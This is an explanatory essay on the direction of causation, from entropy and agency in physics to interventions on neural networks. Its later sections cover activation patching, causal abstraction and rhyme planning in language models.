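The philosopher Mathias Frisch raises the objection about control over the past with a more ordinary example. A pianist who plays the second ending of a repeated passage has almost certainly played the first ending already, so the choice of ending seems to determine what happened a minute ago. But the earlier playing influences the choice, and the correlation would disappear if the pianist chose the ending by tossing a coin. The example therefore counts against accounts that treat any dependence of the past on a decision as influence, but much less against accounts that require an intervention.

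A low-entropy beginning also does not, by itself, imply that explanations can be local. People explain a broken window by a stone and an intact pane a moment earlier, and ignore almost everything else at that moment. The multibaker maps have this locality because each event's rule refers to only a few systems.

### Dissipation and screening-off

The physicist Rovelli traces the asymmetry to the way energy spreads. A stone falls into a pond and sends out rings. If we imagine the pond without the stone and keep its past the same, the water stays calm. If we instead keep its future the same, some earlier motion of the water must have produced the outgoing rings. Mechanics allows this, but we never see it, because disturbed water settles down. The stone arrives with far more energy than a typical water molecule, and the rings form as that energy spreads through the pond.

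Two cases without an entropy gradient have no causal direction of their own. A stone with no more energy than a molecule would leave no detectable effect. And if two stones collide without friction and their velocities change from v₁ and v₂ to w₁ and w₂, we can equally well say that without the collision they would always have moved at v₁ and v₂, or always at w₁ and w₂. People still say that the collision caused the later velocities. Rovelli attributes this to their own direction in time, which comes from the growth of entropy.

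Rovelli also offers a general proof that the direction of causation must come from the entropy gradient, since the elementary laws have no direction in time and only the gradient does. Ebtekar and Hutter's model suggests that this inference is too hasty. The second law requires only that entropy not decrease, so it would allow two systems that never interact to become correlated, provided that the entropy of each rose enough to compensate. This does not happen in the multibaker maps, because the hidden digits start out independent. In these maps, the second law and the existence of records both follow from the causal structure. Low entropy alone is therefore a weaker condition than the initial independence that gives the maps their causal direction. Adlam (2023) looks outside thermodynamics and derives the asymmetry of influence from a requirement that no process in the universe can lead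 to a contradiction.

Ismael's explanation uses conditional independence, which philosophers call screening-off. According to Ismael, the large-scale state of the present, together with the low-entropy beginning, fixes every past event that has a large-scale record, so changing something now makes no difference to their probability. For example, given that the walker's memory holds a 1, the walker's position at time 3 gives no further information about its position at time 1. The same does not hold for future events. Ismael adds that the asymmetry appears only in the large-scale description, which raises the worry that it comes from how we look at the world.

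### The agent's own direction

Price replies that Ismael has still not explained why we cannot affect the past. An observer may be able to use physics to predict what will follow from an action, but Price thinks an agent is more than an observer who happens to be part of the scene. On his view, the explanation must include the fact that agents are themselves asymmetric in time. Ismael thinks the large-scale asymmetry came first and agents emerged to exploit it. Both accept that the asymmetry exists but disagree about what explains it.

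Price's agents need not be human. *Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism* (Milburn, Shrapnel and Evans, 2023) describes a physical system, called a causal agent, that has the necessary parts: actuators that do work on the world, sensors on which the world does work, and a learning machine that adjusts to the correlations between the actuators and sensors.

In the simplest model, the agent fires particles at a small hill. Slow particles roll back and trigger the sensor, while fast ones go over the hill and take their energy with them. At first the agent fires fast and slow particles with equal probability. Each time a particle fails to return, feedback multiplies the probability of firing a fast one by 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, ten lost particles reduce that probability from 0.5 to about 0.17. Eventually the agent fires almost only slow particles, having learned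 that they come back.

Sensors and actuators both need a supply of energy, but a sensor normally rests in its low-energy state and an actuator in its high-energy state. In an earlier paper also titled *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, Milburn and Shrapnel (2020) point out that reversing time in their equations turns each device into the other. An agent built from these devices can therefore act only towards the direction of increasing entropy and learn only about the opposite direction.

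Milburn and colleagues also identify causal relations with the settings of the learning machine. Agents with the same hardware in the same surroundings would share these relations, so they are not a matter of individual opinion. This is the least convincing step in the argument, because the hill returns slow particles whether or not any machine has learned that it does, and a machine with a faulty sensor could learn the wrong rule. The model better supports the more modest claim that an agent's physical construction limits which causal relations it can discover and use.

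The same approach also applies to interventions. Milburn and Shrapnel (2018), in *Classical and Quantum Causal Interventions*, argue that setting a physical quantity requires measuring it and then applying a push that depends on the result. Someone who keeps the result can reverse the operation, but discarding it makes the operation irreversible, because many starting states lead to the same final one. They conclude that Pearl's perfect surgery is physically impossible, since measurement and control always have a thermodynamic cost. Surgery remains valid as a definition, but their argument shows that any actual intervention already has a direction in time.

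### Entropy from cause to effect

In *The Causal Second Law*, Gyenis (2026) connects causes with entropy without assuming anything about the beginning of the universe. An everyday description, such as "there is a burning match and plenty of flammable material in the house", fits a vast number of detailed physical states. Gyenis calls a cause robust if almost all the states that fit it evolve, after a characteristic time, into states that fit the effect. The causal entropy of a description is the volume of the states that fit it, a way of counting them when there are infinitely many.

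The laws of mechanics preserve volume, so the states that fit the cause occupy the same volume after they evolve as before. Almost all of them end up among the states that fit the effect. The states that fit the effect must therefore occupy at least as much volume as those that fit the cause, so causal entropy cannot decrease from a robust cause to its effect.

Three bits illustrate this if we drop the starting condition and count all eight states. Two states fit the description "r = 0 and b = i". Each leads to a state that fits "r = 0", a description shared by four states. Causal entropy has risen from two to four, although the rule maps states one to one.

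Gyenis gives two reasons why the increase is usually strict. First, most effects have several possible causes. Either a match or a lighter can burn a house down, so the states in which the house has burned down must include the results of both. Second, the vocabulary of a science rarely fits the physics exactly. In Gyenis's illustration, the effect covers 36 cells of a grid. The states that lead to it also cover 36 cells, but they form an irregular shape that the science's vocabulary can't describe. The only causes it can describe cover four cells each.

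A more detailed vocabulary reduces this mismatch. At full detail, each description fits a single state, so a robust cause is a state that determines the next one, and the increase from mismatch disappears. Someone who describes a reversible system completely therefore cannot use that increase to tell causes from effects.

Gyenis also denies that the theorem gives time an arrow. A later description can determine an earlier one if almost all the states that fit the later description came from states that fit the earlier one. Gyenis is then willing to call the later description the cause, because it determines the earlier one. In the three-bit world, if r = 0 and b = i at the later time, then r = 0 at the earlier time. Causal entropy again rises from two to four between cause and effect, but the effect comes first here, so causal entropy falls from four to two over time.

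The theorem shows only that an effect cannot have less causal entropy than its robust cause. To conclude that causal entropy cannot fall over time, we must also assume that causes come before their effects. Gyenis therefore doubts arguments such as Rovelli's, which derive the order of cause and effect from the growth of entropy, until someone explains where the direction of that growth comes from. We still need a condition at one end of time, such as r = 0 at the start, to determine whether the cause or the effect comes first.

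### Interveners inside the world

Pearl holds that causality disappears from a model of the whole universe because such a model no longer distinguishes the manipulator from what is manipulated. Scientists avoid this by treating one part of the world as the system and the rest as background, and Pearl holds that this choice gives cause and effect their direction. Ismael considers this account misleadingly incomplete. One can choose later variables as inputs and calculate earlier ones from them, but if the low-entropy past stays fixed, changing the later variables makes no difference to anything on record.

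Ebtekar and Hutter accept Pearl's point for their model universe as a whole. There the graph describes only probabilities, because a do-operation would mean changing the law and nobody is outside to change it. They keep the causal reading for a part of that universe. The memory responds to the walker's position as it would if the position were set from outside, and a universe with many copies of the memory, each next to a different walker, would contain the equivalent of an experiment.

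On the setting view, an intervener doesn't have to stand outside the system, because replacing an equation requires no process at all. The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger has objected that interventions which need only be logically possible are unnecessary, since one could simply say what would happen to Y if X were different, and interventionism would become an ordinary counterfactual theory. The possibility-constrained view avoids this objection by requiring a coherent process, but that process only has to lie outside the variables under test, not outside the universe.

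In the three-bit world, i can serve as an intervener on r because a separate coin flip set its value, independently of b. It is still part of the world and obeys the same law as the other bits. If i always copied b, r would stay at 0 in every history, and nobody inside that world could find out that i affects r.

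## Overwriting the inside of a trained network

A trained network is easier to intervene on than a gas or a universe. A program can halt a run partway, overwrite any number inside the network and let the run continue. One run from input to output is a forward pass, and the numbers held in the network's internal units during the run are its activations. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the forward pass of a small network as a structural causal model:

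H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2).

X is the input and the only outside variable. H1 and H2 are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. Each equation is a separate piece of the program, so an experimenter can replace one and keep the others. Overwriting a layer therefore counts as an intervention under both the setting view and the possibility-constrained view.

### Activation patching

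Activation patching means overwriting an activation in one run with its value from another and recomputing what follows. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on this "clean" prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" prompt, for example one in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John".
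3. Start the corrupted run again and stop at the component under test.
4. Overwrite that component's activations with the stored ones.
5. Recompute everything that depends on them and compare the outputs.

Let g be the score the network gives to "Mary" minus the score it gives to "John". Asiaee measures how much of the clean behaviour the patch restores:

recovery = (g patched − g corrupted) / (g clean − g corrupted).

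If g is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, the recovery is 5/6, or about 83%. In GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, restoring only three attention heads (components that move information between words) gave an average recovery of 96%, and restoring 13 gave 97%.

The fifth step gives the effect its direction, because the experimenter recomputes the later layers and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Suppose H1 = X + 1, H2 = 2 × H1 and Y = H2 − 4. An input of 2 gives H1 = 3, H2 = 6 and Y = 2. If we overwrite H2 with 10, its value for an input of 4, Y becomes 6, but X is still 2 and H1 is still 3. We could also use the same equations to calculate backwards from H2 = 10 to H1 = 5 and X = 4. The result is what the input would have been if the program had reached H2 = 10 without the overwrite, which is a backtracking counterfactual.

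Recomputing forwards is not arbitrary, because the program itself computes in that direction. If a hardware fault altered H2 in the middle of a run, Y would change and H1 would not, even with no experimenter involved. However, an earlier step doesn't always cause a later one. A processor may calculate one unit of a layer before its neighbour, but overwriting the first doesn't change the second, because neither unit's equation includes the other.

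### How deterministic real models are

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so the random seed is a second outside variable alongside the prompt. At a "temperature" of 0, the program always picks the most probable token, so the seed has no effect.

Even at temperature 0, most online services can give different answers to the same prompt. This happens because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that the order changes mainly because of batch size, the number of requests the server handles together, which varies with how busy the server is. The paper rejects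 the common explanation that answers differ mainly because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, since a typical forward pass contains no operation that depends on which processor finishes first.

Thinking Machines ran the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After the engineers rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 completions were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, a program for running language models.

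Batch size is therefore another outside variable. The server is deterministic given all the requests it receives, but a single user can't see the other requests. An experimenter who patches a model on a private machine can keep the batch size, hardware and software the same in the patched and unpatched runs, so any difference between the outputs is due to the patch.

### A hidden state that fixes the prompt

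In the small numerical network above, each value of H2 belongs to only one input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers, the type of network used in most language models, almost certainly give different activations at the last token for different prompts. A function that never gives the same result for two inputs is called injective. The result is surprising because a transformer's components discard information. One component, for example, rescales each list of numbers to a standard size, so the original size is lost.

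The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final activations as a function of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two prompts. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same final activations. Training preserves this result, because a step of gradient descent, the usual training method, can stretch and bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume. The conclusion holds for all prompts up to a given length at once, because there are only finitely many of them.

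The proof assumes smooth components and exact arithmetic. It also fails for specially constructed weights, such as weights that represent two tokens by the same numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also checked real models. In each of six models, they compared every pair of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. Storing the weights at lower precision did not produce any either.

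An algorithm called SIPIT recovers the prompt from the activations at one layer. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so SIPIT can try candidates for the first token until the activations match, then do the same for each later token. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts tested on GPT-2 Small exactly, in 28 seconds on average. SIPIT needs the activations at every position. Recovery from the last position alone is possible in principle, but nobody had an efficient method for it.

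The result applies to prompts made of real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not invertible for arbitrary numerical inputs, which can produce nearly the same output as a prompt without resembling the prompt.

The earlier prompt can be recovered from a hidden state even though the state didn't cause it. If an experimenter gives the network one prompt and overwrites a whole layer with activations from another, SIPIT would return the second prompt, not the one the network received. The state is normally perfect evidence of the prompt, but overwriting it breaks this link without changing the prompt. Similarly, pushing the needle of the barometer in the first section changes the reading but not the air pressure.

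### Two units that always agree

Patching can also distinguish two activations that are always equal. Suppose a layer has two units that both copy the input, and the output depends only on one of them:

h1 = x, h2 = x, y = h1.

Both units predict y perfectly, so a probe (a small classifier trained to read a fact off a network's activations) would work equally well on either. But of the two, only h1 changes y when patched.

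We could also describe the layer by the sum and difference of its units, u = h1 + h2 and v = h1 − h2. These contain the same information as h1 and h2, and the output is y = (u + v)/2. On every real input, v is 0, so it doesn't help predict y. Setting v to a nonzero value still changes y, as the table shows for x = 3.

| | h1 | h2 | u | v | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
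| Set h1 to 5, keep h2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Set h2 to 5, keep h1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| Set v to 2, keep u | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Set u to 10, keep v | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The effect of setting v depends on what we keep fixed. If we describe the layer by h1 and v instead, setting v to 2 changes h2 from 3 to 1 and leaves y at 3. The instruction "set v" is therefore incomplete, as "warm the gas" was for the cylinder.

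Setting v to 2 and patching h1 alone both make h1 and h2 unequal, which never happens on a real input. Ruling out such states would leave only changes that move both units together, as in the last row, and these can't show which of the two units y depends on.

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) uses a rule of this kind. Researchers often test units by setting them to zero, which can put the network in a state that no input produces. Bleher instead shifts the input gradually until the chosen units are off, and records which other units change. One test used a small hand-built network that assigns points in the plane to four quadrants. The links that appeared earliest ran in both directions between the units that detect the sign of each coordinate and the later unit that detects the quadrant. We should expect this, because shifting the input to switch off a later unit changes the earlier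 units too. The method shows which units change together in states that inputs can produce, but unlike overwriting, it doesn't show which unit affects which.

The injectivity result has a similar consequence for language models. No two prompts produce the same complete layer state, so patching in the whole layer from one prompt's run just continues that run. To learn what part of a layer does, an experimenter has to mix activations from two runs, and the mixture will hardly ever match the state of any prompt. Experimenters therefore can't learn much about a network's parts unless they allow interventions to create states that no input produces.

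Some of these interventions are more informative than others. Although v affects y, it never varies on real inputs, so it explains none of the differences between the network's ordinary outputs. It is natural to require that a variable both vary on real inputs and change the output when set. Of the two units, only h1 does both.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers usually care less about single units than about variables that people understand, such as who gave the drink. In the Mary and John example, a simple algorithm records whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Causal abstraction defines what it means for a network to implement such an algorithm. It requires a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables under which interventions on the network and on the algorithm have matching effects.

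The usual test is an interchange intervention, which uses a base input and a source input. The experimenter takes a variable's value from the source run and inserts it into the base run, once in the algorithm and once in the network. In this example, the variable is whether the giver is named first or second. John is named second in the base sentence and gives the drink, so the answer is "Mary". If the giver is named first in the source sentence, the algorithm's answer after the swap is "John". The network passes if it also answers "John". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the two agree.

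The variable may be spread over many units, so researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function that describes a layer by new coordinates, as u and v did for h1 and h2. They swap one of the new coordinates and convert the result back into activations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, almost any network matches any algorithm for its task. The proof covers swaps of values that actual inputs can produce, and makes five assumptions:

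- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as finite texts can.
- The state of each layer fixes the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. At the input, nothing has been swapped, and the network agrees with the algorithm because it solves the task. At a layer that is supposed to hold the giver variable, each state comes from only one input, so the map can work like a lookup table. It puts "first" or "second" in one coordinate and everything else about the input in the spare one. A swap then combines "first" with the rest of the base sentence. The map has to convert this combination into a set of activations, and the proof uses one from which the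 remaining layers output "John". The third assumption guarantees that such a set exists. The spare coordinate also preserves the values of earlier variables, so the construction can continue at the next layer.

The map computes who the giver was, so the network need not have done so. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of finding a general rule.

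The proof does not imply that training would find such a map, so they also tried to train some. They used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learned the Mary and John task, but flexible nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size, which had random weights. In the largest model, linear maps, which only form weighted sums of activations, improved roughly in step with the model's own ability.

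These maps did not always work. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for one algorithm that compares pairs of number lists, even with a nonlinear map, probably because the map was too small. Accuracy was also low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data.

Testing on new names is therefore one way to detect a memorised match. Another is to allow only linear maps, but this assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, and evidence suggests that they sometimes do not. A third is to report how complex a map must be to reach a given accuracy, although Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance the two. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) likewise treat a match as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network implements an algorithm. They define an interpretation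 relative to a chosen level of detail, because definitions without one lead to absurd results about which algorithms are equivalent.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the map to linear functions rules out lookup tables, but not every false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with one extra unit. The unit records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine (g = −1) or feminine (g = 1), and nothing later in the network depends on it. Elsewhere in the same layer, a quantity s determines whether the model writes "is" (s < 0) or "are" (s > 0). A singular subject of either gender gives s = −1.

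We can also describe the layer by p = 3g + s and q = 3g − s, then swap p between two sentences. The numbers are only illustrative, but this example shows how the false match arises.

| | g | s | p | q | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man" | −1 | −1 | −4 | −2 | is |
| Source: "The woman" | 1 | −1 | 2 | 4 | is |
| Base with p from the source | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | are |

Swapping p makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, even though g has no effect on anything. The new coordinate p combines g, which separates the inputs, with s, which changes the output. *Parasite Features* calls such a combination a parasite feature. It meets the requirement suggested above, since p varies on real inputs and setting it changes the verb.

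This effect appeared in real models in the 2026 experiments. One map connected the subject's gender to whether the verb was singular or plural in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Another concerned addition in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. When the model adds 27 and 64, the ones digits produce a carry and the answer is 91. Inserting "no carry" from another sum should change the answer to 81. Maps that only rotate the coordinates could not do this reliably, but adding a linear change to just two coordinates worked well.

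Two results suggested that the model did not add in this way. Removing the two coordinates reduced its accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, though this is not conclusive, because later parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing one. A map could also use the same information about carrying to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which no carry would do.

An earlier dispute concerned directions like v, which are zero on real inputs. As *Parasite Features* recounts, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that patching can produce an effect by combining such a dormant direction with one that later layers ignore. They considered the resulting explanations unfaithful to the model. Wu and colleagues replied that using an ignored direction is not wrong in itself. The two-unit example supports this reply. Patching u changes both h1 and h2, and although y does not depend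 on h2, the result is the same as in an ordinary run with a different input.

Parasite features are harder to exclude, because the direction that steers the output can be active on real inputs. The model may even reach the altered state naturally from other inputs, so checking that a state is attainable would not always expose these features. Evidence about the path from g to s would help, such as whether anything in the model normally carries information along it.

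How good a match appears also depends on which interventions one tries. Asiaee tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. One of its layers had 512 units, and a simplified version kept the 256 whose activations varied most. Each test replaced the values of some retained units with their values from another image. The full and simplified networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of having its value replaced, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

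Asiaee's main contribution is a way to put error bounds on such scores that remain valid even if the researcher checks them repeatedly and stops when they look good. At the milder setting, the better of two versions needed 64 tests to certify at least 90% agreement, while the other needed 1,141. At the harsher setting, none of the simplified networks met this standard. The bounds certify average agreement over a stated set of interventions, but Asiaee notes they cannot show that the simplified network captures the right causal structure.

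### Which arrows the architecture fixes

A network's architecture specifies which units feed into which, and so determines which arrows are impossible. In a single forward pass, later layers don't affect earlier ones, and units in the same layer don't affect one another. The weights determine which of the remaining connections have any effect. Re-describing each layer separately preserves the order between layers, since any mixture of H2's units still depends on H1 and not the reverse. However, it can change which quantities within a layer affect the output, as with v and p.

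The direction between human-level variables is less certain. Suppose a network reads a weather report and answers whether water will freeze. One algorithm works out the temperature in Celsius, converts it to Fahrenheit and compares the result with 32. Another works out Fahrenheit first, converts it to Celsius and compares that with 0. Setting the Celsius value changes the Fahrenheit value in the first algorithm but not in the second. A network with enough layers matches both algorithms if the maps are unrestricted.

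Linear maps don't settle this case either. If two successive layers each contain a number that represents the temperature, we can label the earlier one Celsius and the later one Fahrenheit, or the reverse, because each scale is a simple rescaling of the other. So patching can show that the earlier number affects the later one, but not that Celsius affects Fahrenheit.

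## A rhyme chosen before the line is written

Within a forward pass, later layers don't affect earlier ones. A language model also writes text in order, one token at a time, yet the last word of a line sometimes seems to determine the words before it. Researchers have mostly studied this in rhyming couplets, where the first line restricts how the second can end.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The words "like a" set up "rabbit", although the model wrote them first.

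### Suppressing and adding a planned word

To find out how this happened, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to approximate the model's activations with 30 million features. Each feature is active on only a few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the rhyming sound activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then promoted features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable.

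Because the second network is only an approximation, they tested these links by changing activations in the original model:

- When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to write a line that led to "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".
- They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from another poem, trying this at each token in turn. The last word changed only when they did it at the line break.
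- They added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the added word in 70% of cases.

One of these poems began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model's own second line ended in "night". With "green" added, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With "rabbit", it became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In both cases, the earlier words changed to suit the new ending.

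Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their second network may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always choose the rhyme in advance.

### Why nothing runs backwards

Lindsey and colleagues write that the model "reasons backwards" from the rhyme. This describes what the activations represent, and the causes still run forwards. Let F be the first line, N the activations at the line break, M the middle words of the second line and R its last word. Then

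N = f(F), M = g(F, N), R = h(F, N, M).

N represents a later word, but it is an earlier state and a common cause of M and R, so changing N changes both. Replacing "rabbit" after the model has written it does not change "like a starving". If someone stops the program just before the last word, "rabbit" never appears, but N has already affected the middle of the line. We can still say that if the line had ended in "habit", the middle would probably have been different. This is a backtracking counterfactual, which reasons from R back to N and then forward to M.

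The model's architecture guarantees this direction. In a transformer, information moves between positions only through attention. For each position, an attention head scores every position, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. An attention mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight 0. With three tokens and otherwise equal scores, the weights are:

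| | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| At token 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| At token 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Changing token 3 can't affect the first two rows. The same mask applies at every layer, so the output at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position.

This remains true when the later word is already in the input. A model that reads a finished couplet processes all its positions in parallel, so it computes the first layer at "rabbit" before the second layer at the line break. But replacing "rabbit" with "habit" leaves every activation at the line break unchanged, because the attention mask blocks connections from later positions to earlier ones.

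### Where other models keep the rhyme

Every model with this mask has the same causal direction, but models differ in where they store the rhyme and how much it shapes the line. In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average activation for first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models, but adding it at the line break had a strong effect only in Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

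Steering also changed the middle of the line. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check whether the new middle words led to the new rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the models to supply the last word again. The models chose the intended rhyme more often than chance for ordinary lines, and about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones.

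*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found less advance planning of rhymes in Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Steering could change the rhyme in the larger models with about 40% accuracy. However, a steered model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after the line it wrote under steering than after its original line. In most cases, the model seemed to retrieve the rhyme from earlier text only near the end of the second line.

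The difference may come partly from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, so the model could get the rhyme from there regardless of the middle words. Maar and colleagues removed that source, which makes their test more sensitive to small changes in the middle words.

Hanna and Ameisen did find clear planning over shorter distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model had active features for "accountant", and these made "an" more likely than "a". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model had gotten right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases the model had gotten wrong.

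A rhyme can also be readable from a model's activations at the line break when those activations don't affect the completion. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme from activations, and the probes worked at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced the activations at every layer with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The table gives the percentage of completions that took the new rhyme, with 100 completions per entry.

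| Model | Patch at the last word of line 1 | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In ten smaller models, patching the line break gave the new rhyme at most 7% of the time, so the activations there were a sign of the coming rhyme but not a cause of it. Gemma 3 27B was the exception. Around layer 30, attention heads copied the rhyme from the word before the line break to the line break itself, and from there it passed to the later words. Patching only what five of those heads copied changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, compared with 63% for overwriting the whole state of the line break at the best single layer.

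Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Haiku result in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a word's feature at the line break made the new line start with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the added word and keeps the poem's original rhyme. Jacopin also replaced the whole state at the line break with the state from a poem that differed only in the rhyming word. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. These models are much smaller than Haiku, so the results limit how far the Haiku finding generalises but don't refute it.

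Jacopin's controls also show a weakness in testing an intervention at each token in turn. When the prompt ended just before the rhyme, adding a rhyme feature worked best at the final token, but random features also had their largest effects there. A change there acts directly on the next word, so the best place to intervene need not be where the model normally selects the rhyme. This objection is weaker for Haiku, where the intervention worked at a token several words before the rhyme.

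### How training lets later words shape earlier activations

Later words do affect earlier activations in one sense, through training. A model in training reads existing texts and predicts each next token, and its loss measures how wrong the predictions were. The loss on a late word depends partly on activations at earlier positions, because attention carries them forward. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the total training signal as

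∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θᵢ} ℓⱼ.

Here ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, and θᵢ is the weights as the model uses them at position i. The model uses the same weights at every position, so training adds up all these contributions. The terms with j greater than i adjust how the model computes earlier activations to reduce the error on later words.

Suppose position 1 computes h = w × x, and only position 2 uses h, as its prediction of a target value of 1. With x = 1 and w = 0.5, h is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −1. Training moves w against the slope, and a step of 0.25 times the slope's size raises w to 0.75. The next run on the same input therefore has h = 0.75, but the update does not change the value of h in the first run. The program calculates the slopes from later positions back to earlier ones, but only after the forward pass,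 and it uses them only to change the weights. A late word in a past training run therefore influences an early activation in a future run.

Wu and colleagues asked whether this makes models compute things that are useless for the next token but help with later ones, which they called pre-caching. The alternative, "breadcrumbs", is that whatever helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones. To distinguish the two, they trained "myopic" models without the terms in which j is greater than i.

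In an artificial task, the model sometimes had to apply a complicated function to each of the ten previous inputs and add up the results. This is much easier if the model calculates the function for each input as it arrives. When the task required the sum 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Training can therefore produce pre-caching when a task requires it.

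The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. Myopic training raised the loss of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from 3.28 to 3.40, while a version that couldn't use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. Breadcrumbs alone could therefore provide most of the benefit of earlier activations. The increase in loss from myopic training grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, although those models had already had ordinary training before the experiment.

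The "accountant" features can be breadcrumbs, since they help the model choose between "a" and "an" as the next word. The "rabbit" features in Haiku are harder to explain this way, because the next word was "His", which could start a line with many different endings.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, added another explanation. Because the model uses the same weights at every position, it may compute a feature at one position only because it helped at another during training. They also found that myopic training raised loss more than Wu and colleagues had found, from 2.53 to 3.29 in tiny models of children's stories. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different texts and Rofin and colleagues also blocked the signal to the weights that prepare earlier positions for attention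 to read. Wu and colleagues had left that signal in place.

In Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues found that features with mostly delayed effects contributed less to forecasts of the next few tokens than features with mostly immediate effects. This supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis for ordinary text, but it is weak evidence about rhyme in larger models, since Jacopin found no rhyme plan at the line break in Gemma 2 2B. The training task also matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on artificial grammars mainly encoded the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths encoded information about later ones.

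The later words in this kind of training come from existing texts. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still continues from the "an" in the text. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan, and that models trained on their own outputs may face more pressure because they have to continue from their mistakes. The model's own later words then change the weights that produce its earlier activations, but again only for future runs.

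### When the last word comes first

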